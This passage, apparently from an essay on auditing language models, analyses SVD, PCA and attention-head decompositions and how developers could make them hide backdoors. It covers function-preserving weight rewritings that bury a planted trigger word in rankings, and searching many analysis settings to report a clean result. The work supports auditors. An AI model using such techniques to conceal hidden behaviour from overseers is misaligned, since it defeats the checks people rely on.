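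Kim's measurements of eight public models also support the view that ordinary models are fairly typical. Equalising the norms of the paired matrices in their attention heads required scaling factors close to 1, from 0.84 to 1.08. A developer who rescaled heads by a factor of 100 would therefore produce a conspicuous model. But even mild rescaling changed which heads Kim's rankings selected, and in one test the two selections led to accuracies 18 points apart.

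An unusual set of weights also doesn't prove bad intent. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, often begins by evening out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers. Some other compression methods rotate the model's internal coordinates before deleting some of them. Both steps change the weights but not the function the model computes, so an auditor who receives a compressed model may be analyzing rewritten weights without anyone having planned it.

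### Products that do not depend on the internal basis

One remedy is to decompose something that the rewriting can't change. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query W_Q h by a key W_K h′:

score = (W_Q h)·(W_K h′) = hᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)h′

For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves the product W_QᵀW_K unchanged, but the separate matrices and their singular vectors can change almost arbitrarily. For example, if W_Q = diag(3, 1) and W_K = diag(2, 3), the rescaled pair diag(0.5, 1) and diag(12, 3) has the same product, diag(6, 3). An analyst who decomposes the product therefore finds (1, 0) as the top singular vector in both cases. The OV matrix, the product of a head's value and output matrices, also stays the same when its factors are rescaled in this way.

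The query-key product is also a more natural place to look for meaning. Franco and colleagues prove that if a model's features are evenly spread and a head attends to only one pair of them, the strongest singular directions of the trained product line up exactly with that pair.

Products have limits, however. Many recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The product then depends on the distance Δ between the two tokens:

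Ω(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that RoPE greatly reduces the freedom to rewrite the query and key matrices but does not restrict rewriting the value and output matrices. The toy rescaling, for instance, would change the scores at other distances. But the analyst now also has to choose a distance. At a distance where R is a quarter turn, the toy product has rows (0, 9) and (−2, 0). The strongest key direction is then (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and its readout begins with "sea" instead of "red".

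Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turns this dependence on distance into a measurement. For each head, Bento computes

ρ = average over Δ of ‖Ω(Δ) − Ω(0)‖² / ‖Ω(0)‖²

at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A low ρ means that the head's scores depend little on position. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head, one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. A quantity that does not depend on the head's internal basis can therefore say something about what a head does. But ρ measures what a head is able to do, not what it does on a given text, and many heads with a low ρ are not induction heads.

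Behaviour does not fully determine even the query-key product. Attention depends only on the differences between a query's scores, so scores of 2 and 1 have the same effect as scores of 7 and 6. If all keys share a constant component, a developer could change the product along that component without changing the attention. Bento expects ordinary training to discourage such components because it penalizes large weights, but a developer could add them deliberately by rewriting the weights.

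An MLP applies a nonlinear function between its two weight matrices, so the product of the matrices may not show what the block does. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. Rescaling the hidden units doesn't change the product of the two matrices, but that product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network outputs 0 for every input.

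### Putting weights in a standard form

Another remedy is to convert every model to an agreed form before decomposing it. For a pair of matrices A and B that a developer can rescale against each other, Kim multiplies B by c and divides A by c, where

c = √(‖A‖ / ‖B‖)

If the norms are 8 and 2, then c is 2, and both norms become 4. With this balancing, the top three heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 tests.

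A similar step works for hidden units. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes an earlier method, equi-normalization, which rebalances ReLU units towards the version of the network with the smallest weights. In the toy network, the first unit's input and output weights have lengths of 3 and 2 before the rescaling and 0.5 and 12 after it. The lengths multiply to 6 in both cases, so balancing sets each to √6. The second unit's lengths multiply to 3, so each becomes √3. Balancing therefore turns both versions of the network into W₁ = W₂ = diag(2.45, 1.73), and the analyst reports "red" for both matrices, whichever version the developer supplied.

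However, neither version gave that answer before balancing, and a different standard form would give another. If every unit's input weights had to have length one, W₁ would be the identity matrix, and its directions would be tied. The standard form is therefore one more setting someone has to choose. It makes the result independent of the developer's rewriting, but not correct. Kim found that balancing led to the same heads being selected for both versions of a classifier, but removing them could still ruin its accuracy. Kim's method also covers only rescaling, so it can't undo a general change of basis inside a head.

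Comparing two models requires an additional step, because their hidden units may be in different orders. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to detect whether one model descends from another, even if someone has tried to disguise the connection. Comparing products of weight matrices still works after simple rewritings of the weights, but the paper describes other rewritings that defeat it. A more robust test first matches the hidden units of the two models by their activations, then measures how similar the matched models are. This test still worked against the disguises tried in the paper, even when whole layers were retrained from scratch.

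An auditor could match units the same way before subtracting a base model. The evidence for this is indirect, because Zhu and colleagues tested whether models shared an ancestor, not what a fine-tune had changed.

Fingerprints based on singular values and eigenvalues can avoid the matching. The fingerprint in *SELF* (2025) barely changed under rewritings that substantially altered the query and key weights. These fingerprints contain no directions that an analyst could turn into tokens, so they can help establish where a model came from but not what it has learned to do.

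### Combining weights with activations and outputs

The rewritings of hidden units and attention heads described above leave the residual stream unchanged, so methods that read its activations give the same results. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a function-preserving rewriting of their whale backdoor moved the target word from 1st to 101st place in the best weight-based method's ranking, while the activation and output comparisons did not change.

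Mason-Williams and colleagues also recommend methods that run data through the model. For each replaced layer in their small networks, they measured how often its neurons disagreed with the original ones about whether to activate. Disagreement had an average correlation of −0.78 with accuracy, against −0.05 for α. This is unsurprising, because a layer that responds much as the original did gives the rest of the network nearly the same input. The measure also needs the original layer for comparison. Another data-based measure did less well, so using data does not guarantee a strong correlation.

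Activation and output comparisons have the opposite weakness, because a developer can train away the traces they rely on. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use both families of methods. A developer would then have to defeat both at once, which is harder but may still be possible.

Some function-preserving rewritings change a model's activations as well as its weights, and only its outputs stay the same under all of them. Compression methods that rotate internal coordinates, for example, can rotate the residual stream itself. The activations of the compressed model and its base model are then in different coordinates, and an auditor has to align them before subtracting one from the other.

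Disagreement between the families can also give the auditor a reason to ask whether someone has rewritten the weights, for example when the activations point to a behaviour that the weight difference does not show. A weight difference that is large in every direction after a supposedly small update is another reason to ask. Compression could explain either result, but the developer should be able to document it and supply the weights from before compression.

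## Trying many settings and reporting one

The previous sections mostly varied one choice at a time. A developer who prepares evidence for an audit makes all of these choices together, so the options multiply. Suppose an analyst considers four ranks, three normalizations, each of a model's 32 layers, and five bodies of reference text. This gives

4 × 3 × 32 × 5 = 1,920

specifications, all of them deterministic. With a method that starts from random numbers, ten seeds would raise the count to 19,200. Both figures leave out the readout, and adding the three lenses that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared would triple them.

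Trying many specifications takes little effort. The analyst can use a single SVD for every rank, and can store a model's activations once and reuse them for every normalization. *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* (Poldrack, 2026) gives an example from ordinary statistics. Poldrack asked how the length of penguins' bills relates to their depth, and combined three ways of handling species with 16 combinations of four other variables. His laptop fitted all 48 models in about a second. In most of them, longer bills were deeper, but some that ignored species gave the opposite result. Longer bills are deeper within each species, and the negative relationship appears only when the species are pooled. An analyst who wanted a negative result could report one of the models that produced it and not look for this explanation.

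### How selection adds up

Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that an audit should find, and that any one specification has a 1 percent chance of missing it and looking clean. If an analyst tries n independent specifications, the chance that at least one looks clean is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 26 percent for 30 specifications and 95 percent for 300. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed chance of a miss.

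| Chance that one specification looks clean | Best of 30 | Best of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | almost 100% |

These numbers are illustrative. The real chance depends on the method and the behaviour, and can be much higher than 5 percent. An auditor who read only the first 20 tokens of each logit lens list from Petrowitsch and colleagues would have missed three of the six backdoors.

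Real specifications are also not independent. Neighbouring layers often give similar results, and changing the rank may make no difference. If the 32 layers behave like six separate groups, the five references all differ, and rank and normalization do not matter, then the 1,920 specifications offer only 6 × 5 = 30 independent chances. Ten independent seeds would raise this to 300, but SAEs trained with different seeds share many features, so the true figure would be lower.

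Correlation between specifications makes a lucky result less likely, but it also makes any lucky result look more robust. On average, 1 percent of the 1,920 specifications, or about 19, look clean, whether or not they are correlated. If they fall into 30 groups of 64 that always agree, there is a 74 percent chance that none looks clean and a 26 percent chance that at least 64 do. A developer who found a clean group could truthfully report that the result holds at every rank, with every normalization and in the neighbouring layers.

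Data from psychology suggest how strong this correlation can be. In *Meta-analyzing the multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) took data from ten large replication projects and recomputed each study's result under many combinations of arbitrary choices, such as which participants to exclude. A study typically had thousands of possible results, yet only about 30 percent of the 294 studies had any statistically significant result in the predicted direction. If no effects were real and each result had a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm in that direction, 14 independent results per study would be enough to produce this rate. If some effects were real, even fewer would be enough. However, Olsson-Collentine and colleagues varied only choices that left the variables and the statistical model unchanged, and a wider set of choices would have offered more chances of a significant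 result.

They also found that the same choice had inconsistent effects across samples. Similarly, in the rank sweep by Petrowitsch and colleagues, no single number of directions was best for all six backdoors. An auditor therefore can't assume that settings that are lenient on one model will be lenient on the next.

This arithmetic describes a blind search. A developer who already knows that a certain readout is insensitive, or that a certain layer holds little information, can choose it without trying others. The count of specifications tried could then be one, which would falsely reassure the auditor.

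### A perfect score on 182 matrices

The block-wise SVD of Gemma-2-2B shows how a search can become part of a published method. Manvi and Tajreen keep the strongest few components from each block of columns and describe each one by its trigger v, output direction u and strength σ. With the default width of 512 columns, the MLP output matrix has 18 blocks, so keeping two components per block gives 36 directions.

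They compare these with the same number of directions from an SVD of the whole matrix, from its largest columns, and from random numbers. The score is again the average share of the matrix's output that lies along a direction, beyond what a random direction captures, measured on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Layer | MLP output, blocks | MLP output, whole matrix | Attention output, blocks | Attention output, whole matrix |
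|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD summarizes the matrix's local structure poorly. But the score also favours blocks because directions from different blocks can nearly coincide, so it can count the same output more than once. Directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output add up to at most 1, and 36 of them average at most 1/36, or about 0.028. For example, if 90 percent of the output lies along one direction in a plane, that direction and its perpendicular average 50 percent, while two copies of the strong direction average 90 percent, even though the second copy captures no additional output.

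At the default settings, the block directions in layer 12 average 0.122, more than four times the highest average possible for 36 perpendicular directions, so many of them must overlap. The 36 directions from the whole matrix average 0.015 each, but together they account for about half of the output, so the whole-matrix SVD may describe the matrix much better than it appears to in the table.

A second experiment deals with overlap more directly. For each token, Manvi and Tajreen pick eight directions, use them together to rebuild the matrix's output, and measure the share of the output they explain. They then subtract the share that an equally large set of random directions explains, and call the result the coverage lift. The table shows how the coverage lift changes with the number of components per block.

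| Matrix and layer | 1 component | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 0 | 0.225 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.298 |
| MLP output, layer 12 | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.496 | 0.491 | 0.485 |
| MLP output, layer 25 | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 0.303 |
| Attention output, layer 0 | 0.508 | 0.617 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.635 |
| Attention output, layer 12 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.753 |
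| Attention output, layer 25 | 0.405 | 0.432 | 0.453 | 0.478 | 0.485 |

Coverage hardly improves after the first two components, partly because the reconstruction uses eight directions per token however many are available. The flat curves therefore do not mean that the weaker components do nothing. Manvi and Tajreen did not report coverage for the whole-matrix SVD, which would have been the fairest comparison with the blocks.

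The third experiment tested whether adding a direction to the residual stream changed the model's token scores as the direction's readout predicted. For the MLP output matrix, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was close to zero in the first six layers and reached 0.91 in the last layer.

A matrix passes if it meets all the conditions that apply to it:

- The blocks score higher than random directions by a margin of 0.005, or 0.002 for some matrices.
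- They score no more than 0.002 below the largest columns.
- They score at least as high as the whole-matrix SVD, within an allowance that depends on the matrix.
- The trigger predicts the output along u for at least 90 percent of the directions, or else how well it does so is nearly unrelated to the score.
- Coverage reaches a minimum of 0.25, 0.15 or 0.08, depending on the matrix, levels off early and does not collapse later.
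- Adding the direction changes the token scores roughly as predicted, with a rank correlation of at least 0.05 or an overlap of at least 0.05 between the predicted and actual top 20 tokens.

The fourth condition holds almost automatically, and the last requires only two shared tokens out of 20. The last also applies only to the writers from layer 6 onwards, so the 182 passes cover four different tests.

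| Matrices | Number | What they had to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, layers 6 to 25 | 40 | All six conditions |
| Writers, layers 0 to 5 | 12 | The first five |
| MLP gate, query and key matrices | 78 | The first five |
| MLP up-projection and value matrices | 52 | The first five, in a replacement version |

The matrices in the last group failed when used unmodified. For the up-projection, one of the matrices that expand the residual stream inside the MLP, Manvi and Tajreen multiply each row by the average strength of its gate on the Wikipedia text. For the value matrix, they fit a regression from the block's input to the values after attention has mixed them. Both replacements are reasonable, but they depend on the reference text, so the directions no longer come from the weights alone.

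Manvi and Tajreen describe their tests as "pre-registered", which usually means researchers recorded their plan before seeing the results. They do not say where or when they recorded it, and the results seem to have shaped parts of the procedure. They justify exempting the first six layers by pointing to how the results vary with depth. They also write that the attention output matrix in the middle layers "no longer fails" the last condition now that they add the direction after a normalization step, which suggests that it failed in an earlier version.

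The program searches several block widths and fallback versions of the replacement matrices for the best passing trial. Registering such a search in advance does not make it less lenient. If a matrix that should fail has a 10 percent chance of passing one trial, it has a 41 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent trials.

Luck still cannot explain why all 182 matrices passed. Even if each had a 90 percent chance of passing by accident, all of them would pass only about once in 200 million attempts. The result shows that, for every matrix in Gemma-2-2B, at least one of the versions Manvi and Tajreen tried meets the conditions that apply to it, but not that the default settings work everywhere. The raw up-projection and value matrices did fail, so the conditions can reject a matrix, but Manvi and Tajreen do not report whether they would reject a meaningless decomposition.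 Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would have been a good way to check.

Manvi and Tajreen deserve credit for disclosing all of this. They also call the exemption a design choice, ask that early-layer results always be reported, and release their code.

### Many teams, one dataset

Other fields have measured how much results vary among analysts who have no particular reason to want one answer. In the best-known example, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 teams received the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risk. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its usual methods, and answer yes or no to each. No two teams analyzed the data the same way.

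For one hypothesis, 84 percent of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6 percent did. The remaining five ranged from 21 to 37 percent. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with the half expected if they had answered at random. For every hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant result and at least 11 did not. Someone who wanted a particular answer on any of the nine hypotheses could therefore have copied the method of a team that reported it.

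The teams agreed more on the underlying evidence than on their verdicts. Before applying a significance cutoff, most teams had similar maps of brain activity, and even teams with closely matching maps gave opposite answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found confirming evidence for four of the hypotheses. Token readouts have a similar weakness, because a limit of 20 tokens turns a small difference in score into a yes or a no. However, applying the same threshold and region definitions to all the brain maps left about as much disagreement as before, so the cutoff was not the whole problem.

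Some of the spread among the 70 answers came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to the others, and at least four of them had set up their statistical models incorrectly. A reader who saw only one team's answer could not easily have told whether it reflected a defensible choice or an error.

Experts also overestimated how many teams would report the findings. Before the results were public, researchers traded on the share of teams that would report each one. Across the nine hypotheses, team members predicted an average of 60 percent and outside researchers 69 percent, but the true average was below a third. An auditor's judgment that a result is robust may be just as unreliable.

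Agreement can be higher. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a 2025 study of brain measurements made with infrared light, reports on 38 analyses of the same data submitted by research groups. At least 80 percent of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the whole sample. Agreement was lower where earlier research offered weak or inconsistent support. The high agreement is therefore less reassuring for audits of new models, where there may be no earlier research to guide the analyst.

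The broadest evidence comes from Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They picked one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave each claim, with its data, to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 new analyses. About 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or an unclear one, and 2 percent found the opposite. The size of the effect was less stable, with only 34 percent of the new estimates within 0.05 of the original on a standard scale (Cohen's d) and 57 percent within 0.20.

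All of the new analyses agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If each analysis had independently had a 74 percent chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed for only about 22 claims. Some claims therefore held up under almost any analysis, while others depended heavily on the analyst. Claims from experiments held up better than those from observational studies, perhaps because experiments leave analysts fewer choices.

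Aczel and colleagues had removed every study whose original result they tried and failed to reproduce. So for most of the claims they kept, rerunning the original analysis had given the original answer, much as rerunning a deterministic decomposition would. The results still varied when other people made the analysis choices.

The study may understate or overstate the spread in results. Five analysts per claim cannot cover all the reasonable options, and reading the original papers may have kept them close to the original methods. On the other hand, some analysts may have wanted to find something new, and some differences may reflect poor analysis. But neither the analysts' reported expertise nor other experts' ratings suggested that incompetence explained the spread.

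### The dispute over PCA in genetics

A defender of training-free methods could argue that SVD and PCA leave much less to decide than the long chains of statistical decisions in the examples so far. Population genetics is a good test of this argument because the field has relied on PCA for years. Researchers typically plot each person's position on the first two components and treat short distances between people as a sign of shared ancestry.

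Elhaik argues in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (2022) that PCA plots can support almost any conclusion. PCA is deterministic, which he calls "a property that contributes to its perceived robustness". Lund University, where he works, compared PCA to an oven that may always work the same way, but the cake still depends on the ingredients.

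Elhaik tested PCA on a case where the correct answer is known by replacing people with colours. Red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and black is (0, 0, 0), so black is 1 away from each of the other colours. With equal numbers of each colour, the first two components account for 89 percent of the variance, and black is 0.82 away from each of the other colours in a plot of those components.

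Suppose we take 100 samples each of red, green and black but only one of blue. The blue coordinate then has almost no variance, so the plane of the first two principal components nearly coincides with the red-green plane. Blue and black are both zero on the red and green coordinates, so the plot puts blue about 0.01 from black, while red and green are each about 1 from it. An analyst would conclude that black is a kind of blue, and could add that the first two components explain more than 99 percent of the variance.

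Making red or green scarce instead would give the other two answers. In Elhaik's examples with unequal numbers of red, green and blue, the scarcest of the three always came out closest to black. He found the same with human data. Using about 320 Indian samples each time, he made the Indian group resemble Europeans, East Asians or Africans by changing the number of samples from other continents. In each case, the group it resembled had the fewest samples (40 Europeans, 23 East Asians or 25 Africans).

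Elhaik examined 12 common uses of PCA, made more than 200 figures, and concluded that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. The range estimates how many papers interpret PCA plots, not how many he found to be wrong. His examples show that PCA can mislead and an experimenter can direct the result, but they do not measure how often either has happened in published studies.

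Geneticists knew about the central problem before Elhaik. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, warned that uneven sampling strongly influences PCA and that different histories can produce the same plot. McVean also proved that a sample's position follows from the average time since pairs of genomes last shared an ancestor, so the plot has a definite meaning if the reader knows how the researchers sampled the populations.

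dshriner's *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, posted on GitHub, reworks the colour model and separates two steps that the plots combine. PCA first rotates the data, and the analyst then discards some of the components. The rotation alone changes no distances. In the example above, blue and black are still 1 apart if the analyst keeps all three components, so the error comes from combining lopsided sampling with discarding components. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but people who use PCA on genomes or language models nearly always discard components because they cannot read hundreds of them.

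van Waaij, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of population structure inferred by principal component analysis*, offer a more practical answer. They use the chosen components to predict each person's genes and then examine the errors. If the components describe the population well, the errors of different people should be close to unrelated. In the colour example with ten blue samples instead of one, the prediction for every blue sample would be almost black, and all ten would have nearly the same error, (0, 0, 1). The test would pick them out as badly represented even though the plot explains most of the variance.

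Other researchers have found the distortion in their own data. *Tracing the introduction of the invasive common myna using population genomics*, a 2023 study of an invasive bird, compared PCA on all its samples with PCA on more even subsets. It reports that uneven sampling had distorted the components and exaggerated the differences between inbred populations with many samples. This comparison was enough to reveal the problem, but the researchers had to choose to run it.

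In 2024 the journal *eLife* retracted a later paper in which Elhaik and Nima Mohseni made similar criticisms of PCA in physical anthropology. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Behrens, 2024), Elhaik could not verify the findings and no longer stood by them, while Mohseni disagreed with the retraction. The retraction does not undermine the colour examples of 2022, which anyone can recompute by hand.

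The dispute's lesson for language models is narrower than Elhaik's conclusion. PCA can be useful, and a careful reader can detect several of its failures. But even with a fixed formula and almost no settings, it allowed three conflicting conclusions about the same group of people, because the analyst chose the data. An analyst of language models can influence the results in the same way by choosing the mix of reference text.

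### Deliberate selection and forking paths

William Amos, a Cambridge professor who took no part in Elhaik's study, commented in Technology Networks that a researcher who runs PCA several times will always be tempted to pick the output with the best story. That researcher knows the other outputs exist, but analysts can also select results without noticing, when each choice depends on what they have just seen in the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

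Suppose a developer's analyst reads layer 12 and finds a few tokens about deception among many that make no sense. She decides that the layer is noisy, moves on to layer 20, finds only harmless tokens and reports those. If the tokens from layer 12 had been harmless, she would have stopped there. She ran only two analyses, had a technical reason for preferring the second, and may believe that the tokens about deception did not influence her choice.

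Olsson-Collentine and colleagues attribute unintentional selection to hindsight and confirmation bias. They cite surveys in which 50 to 60 percent of psychologists admitted that they had not reported every outcome they measured in a study. They also cite a finding that 67 medical trials from five leading journals left 42 percent of their prespecified outcomes unreported. These figures don't measure how many researchers left out a result because they disliked it.

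Studies with many analysts suggest that results can diverge widely without deliberate selection. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau et al., 2022), 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17 percent were significantly positive. Of the teams' 89 written conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. Neither the researchers' competence nor their existing views explained the differences.

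The teams in such projects usually gain nothing from a particular answer. The spread of their results therefore indicates the range an analyst could choose from, but not which result a developer with a product to release would choose. In the study by Aczel and colleagues, the average effect was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the new analyses. This gap hints at the effect of incentives, since the original researchers may have leaned towards larger effects, but the new analysts may equally have leaned towards smaller ones.

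The auditor needs to know how the developer arrived at a specification because it changes what a clean result is worth. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden behaviour. Each specification looks clean for 90 percent of harmless models and for 1 percent of models with the behaviour. If the developer fixed one specification in advance and it looks clean, the chance that the model has the behaviour is

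0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 1 percent

If the developer could pick the best of 30 independent specifications, almost every harmless model would yield a clean result, but so would 26 percent of the models that have the behaviour. The chance that a model with a clean result has the behaviour is then 0.26 / 1.26, or about 21 percent. With 300 specifications, that chance rises to 49 percent, and a clean result provides almost no evidence that the model is harmless.

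In all three cases, the auditor could receive the same table, code and weights. The calculation also doesn't depend on the developer's motive. The best result from 30 specifications is equally weak evidence whether the analyst settled on it in good faith or searched for it on purpose.

An odd choice of layer or an unexplained departure from a method's default settings could suggest to an outsider that the analyst tried many settings. But as the earlier sections showed, an analyst can defend nearly every option with a technical argument or a published precedent, and can find that defense after seeing the result. Asking the developer may not help, because an analyst who never noticed that they could have chosen differently would honestly answer that there was only one analysis.

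## What an auditor can check

Even without knowing how many specifications a developer tried, an auditor can check a good deal about the reported one, depending on their access. Diakopoulos distinguishes black-box access to a model's inputs and outputs, white-box access to its parameters and code, and "outside-the-box" access to context such as the training data. Decompositions need a finer scale of access, because a developer can hand over the report, the code, the weights and the choice of settings one at a time.

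### From the report to the choice of settings

An auditor who has only the report can check it for missing settings and impossible numbers. For example, 36 perpendicular directions can't each capture 5 percent of a matrix's output, because the total would be 180 percent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat measurement choices as part of the evidence for an interpretation. By that standard, a table of token readouts without its settings is incomplete. But an analyst can still produce a complete and consistent report by choosing the best of 300 candidates.

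By reading the code, an auditor can find choices that the report leaves out, such as a filter on the alphabet or a list of deleted words, and any search that happens inside the program, like Manvi and Tajreen's search over block widths. An auditor without the developer's weights cannot reproduce the table but can run the code on public models with planted backdoors. If the code misses most of them, a clean result on the developer's model is weak evidence. This test catches a developer who chose an insensitive readout from the start and never needed to try another, but not one who tried many sensible settings and kept the one that gave the most favorable result.

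An auditor who has the weights can rerun the analysis as specified, which exposes invented or altered results, and then change the settings one at a time. A clean result that disappears in the next layer or with two more components is fragile, whatever the developer's motives. The auditor can also compare the outputs of the supplied weights with those of the public product to check that both are the same model. This comparison cannot detect weights that were rewritten without changing the model's outputs, and the auditor still depends on the developer for earlier versions of the model.

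An auditor who can also choose the settings, the reference text and the earlier model does not need the developer's specification. The developer can then influence the result only through the weights. But the auditor can now cherry-pick, so someone has to constrain the auditor's choices too.

### Cherry-picking in counterfactual explanations

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how well auditors can detect selection in another form of evidence. A counterfactual explanation names changes to an input that would have altered a model's decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted her if she were a man with an income of €28,000, or if she had a permanent job, an income of €26,000 and were one year older. If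 the bank's policy is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it should report the first, which changes only gender and income, and it has cherry-picked if it reports the second, which changes three features.

In the formal definition, F is the set of models the provider considers, M is the set of explanation methods, and u is a score for how good an explanation is. The admissible explanations for a case x are

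E(x) = {m(f, x) : f in F, m in M}

Each random seed counts as a separate model or method, so every pair gives exactly one explanation. The provider ranks the explanations by u, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

This definition assumes that the provider fixed F, M and u without looking at the results, but an auditor sees only what the provider states. After seeing the explanations, the bank could say it prefers the smallest overall change, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By this measure, the paper's explanation without gender has a distance of 1.025 and the one with gender 1.044, so the bank's choice ranks first. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", where the provider withholds part of the true specification and the selected result appears to follow from the stated specification.

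Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access. Under full procedural access, the provider states the models, methods, score and seeds. They simulated a provider who secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status, using a standard dataset of census records and ten seeds per case. When the provider claimed to report the closest explanation, the auditor could recompute all ten and see that some reported explanations were not the closest. When the provider claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, the first ten cases all fitted the claim, because many explanations tied for the fewest. Among the first 100 cases, eight did not fit. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would miss all such cases about 43 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss them less than 2 percent of the time.

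An auditor with partial access, who lacks a seed or the model itself, for example, may not be able to detect selected explanations from their scores on standard measures of quality. Hinns and colleagues tested this by varying the seeds of the model and of the explanation method, 50 of each, and running every setting with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the explanations produced under the ban changed fewer features on average and so looked better. The method stops at the first explanation that works, so chance can outweigh the effect of the ban. Measures of distance and plausibility did not reliably separate the two groups either. Switching between versions of the method changed the scores more than switching seeds did, which leaves room for cherry-picking even when every method is deterministic.

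An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. Finding one better admissible explanation is enough to prove it, but ruling it out requires checking every admissible explanation. An exception is when the provider claims to use a very simple model. For example, if the explanations imply that raising an applicant's income above €50,000 gets women accepted and men rejected, no linear model of income and gender could have produced them.

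Hinns and colleagues conclude that auditors should verify the specification by checking that the reported explanations follow from the stated procedure, instead of looking for suspicious quality scores. They note that even a perfect reproduction does not show that the provider disclosed every run. Their experiments use one dataset and one family of explanation methods, so the 25 percent figure may not hold elsewhere, but the argument about omittance does not depend on that figure.

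That argument applies fully to decompositions. A developer who picks a layer after seeing the readouts and then cites a paper that recommends it has done what the bank did with its distance measure. Quality scores help as little here as they do for counterfactuals, because swapping nearly tied singular vectors barely changes the reconstruction error.

The formal definition is harder to transfer. Counterfactual explanations have a natural ranking, since a smaller change is a better explanation. No agreed score ranks layer 12 above layer 20 or the logit lens above the J-lens, so an auditor usually cannot say which specification should have come first. Each counterfactual explanation is also easy to check by changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes, whereas a token readout has no equally direct test. Decompositions have no random seeds, though, so the list of specifications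 can be short enough to run in full.

### Re-running and comparing

An auditor who reruns an SVD should first compare the singular values and then the directions, ignoring signs. The absolute cosine similarity between each recomputed direction and the developer's corresponding direction should be 1, apart from rounding. Where singular values nearly tie, the auditor should instead compare the planes the directions span. Any larger mismatch means that the stated specification, applied to these weights, did not produce the developer's table. With an SAE, the auditor could draw this conclusion only after retraining with the same seed, data order and possibly hardware, because otherwise the developer could blame the mismatch on the randomness of training.

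The auditor can often run every specification as well. The grid in the previous section had 1,920, but specifications that differ only in rank share a decomposition, so PCA needs only 3 × 32 × 5 = 480 decompositions. For a model with d = 4,096, each takes roughly 10d³, or 7 × 10¹¹, arithmetic operations. At a modest 10¹¹ operations per second, all 480 take about an hour, plus the time to collect the activations. By comparison, training 15 sets of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, one for each combination of normalization and reference text, would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, even with only one seed each.

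Some training-free methods need more compute than this. A J-lens for the same model, fitted on 1,000 prompts, needs about four million backward passes for each reference text. Reading the results would also take a long time, since even four lists of 20 tokens from each of the 1,920 specifications would add up to 153,600 tokens. A full grid is therefore practical mainly when a program can score each result, for example by the rank of a target word, which requires some idea of what to look for.

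The developer's search matters much less when the auditor can run the full grid. In the previous section's example, 26 percent of models with a hidden behaviour passed when the developer could report the best of 30 specifications. If the auditor sees all 30 results, a harmless model looks clean in 27 of them on average, while a model with the behaviour looks clean in 0.3, so the two are easy to tell apart. Real specifications overlap, which makes this harder, but the auditor still doesn't need to know which ones the developer tried.

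### Multiverse analysis

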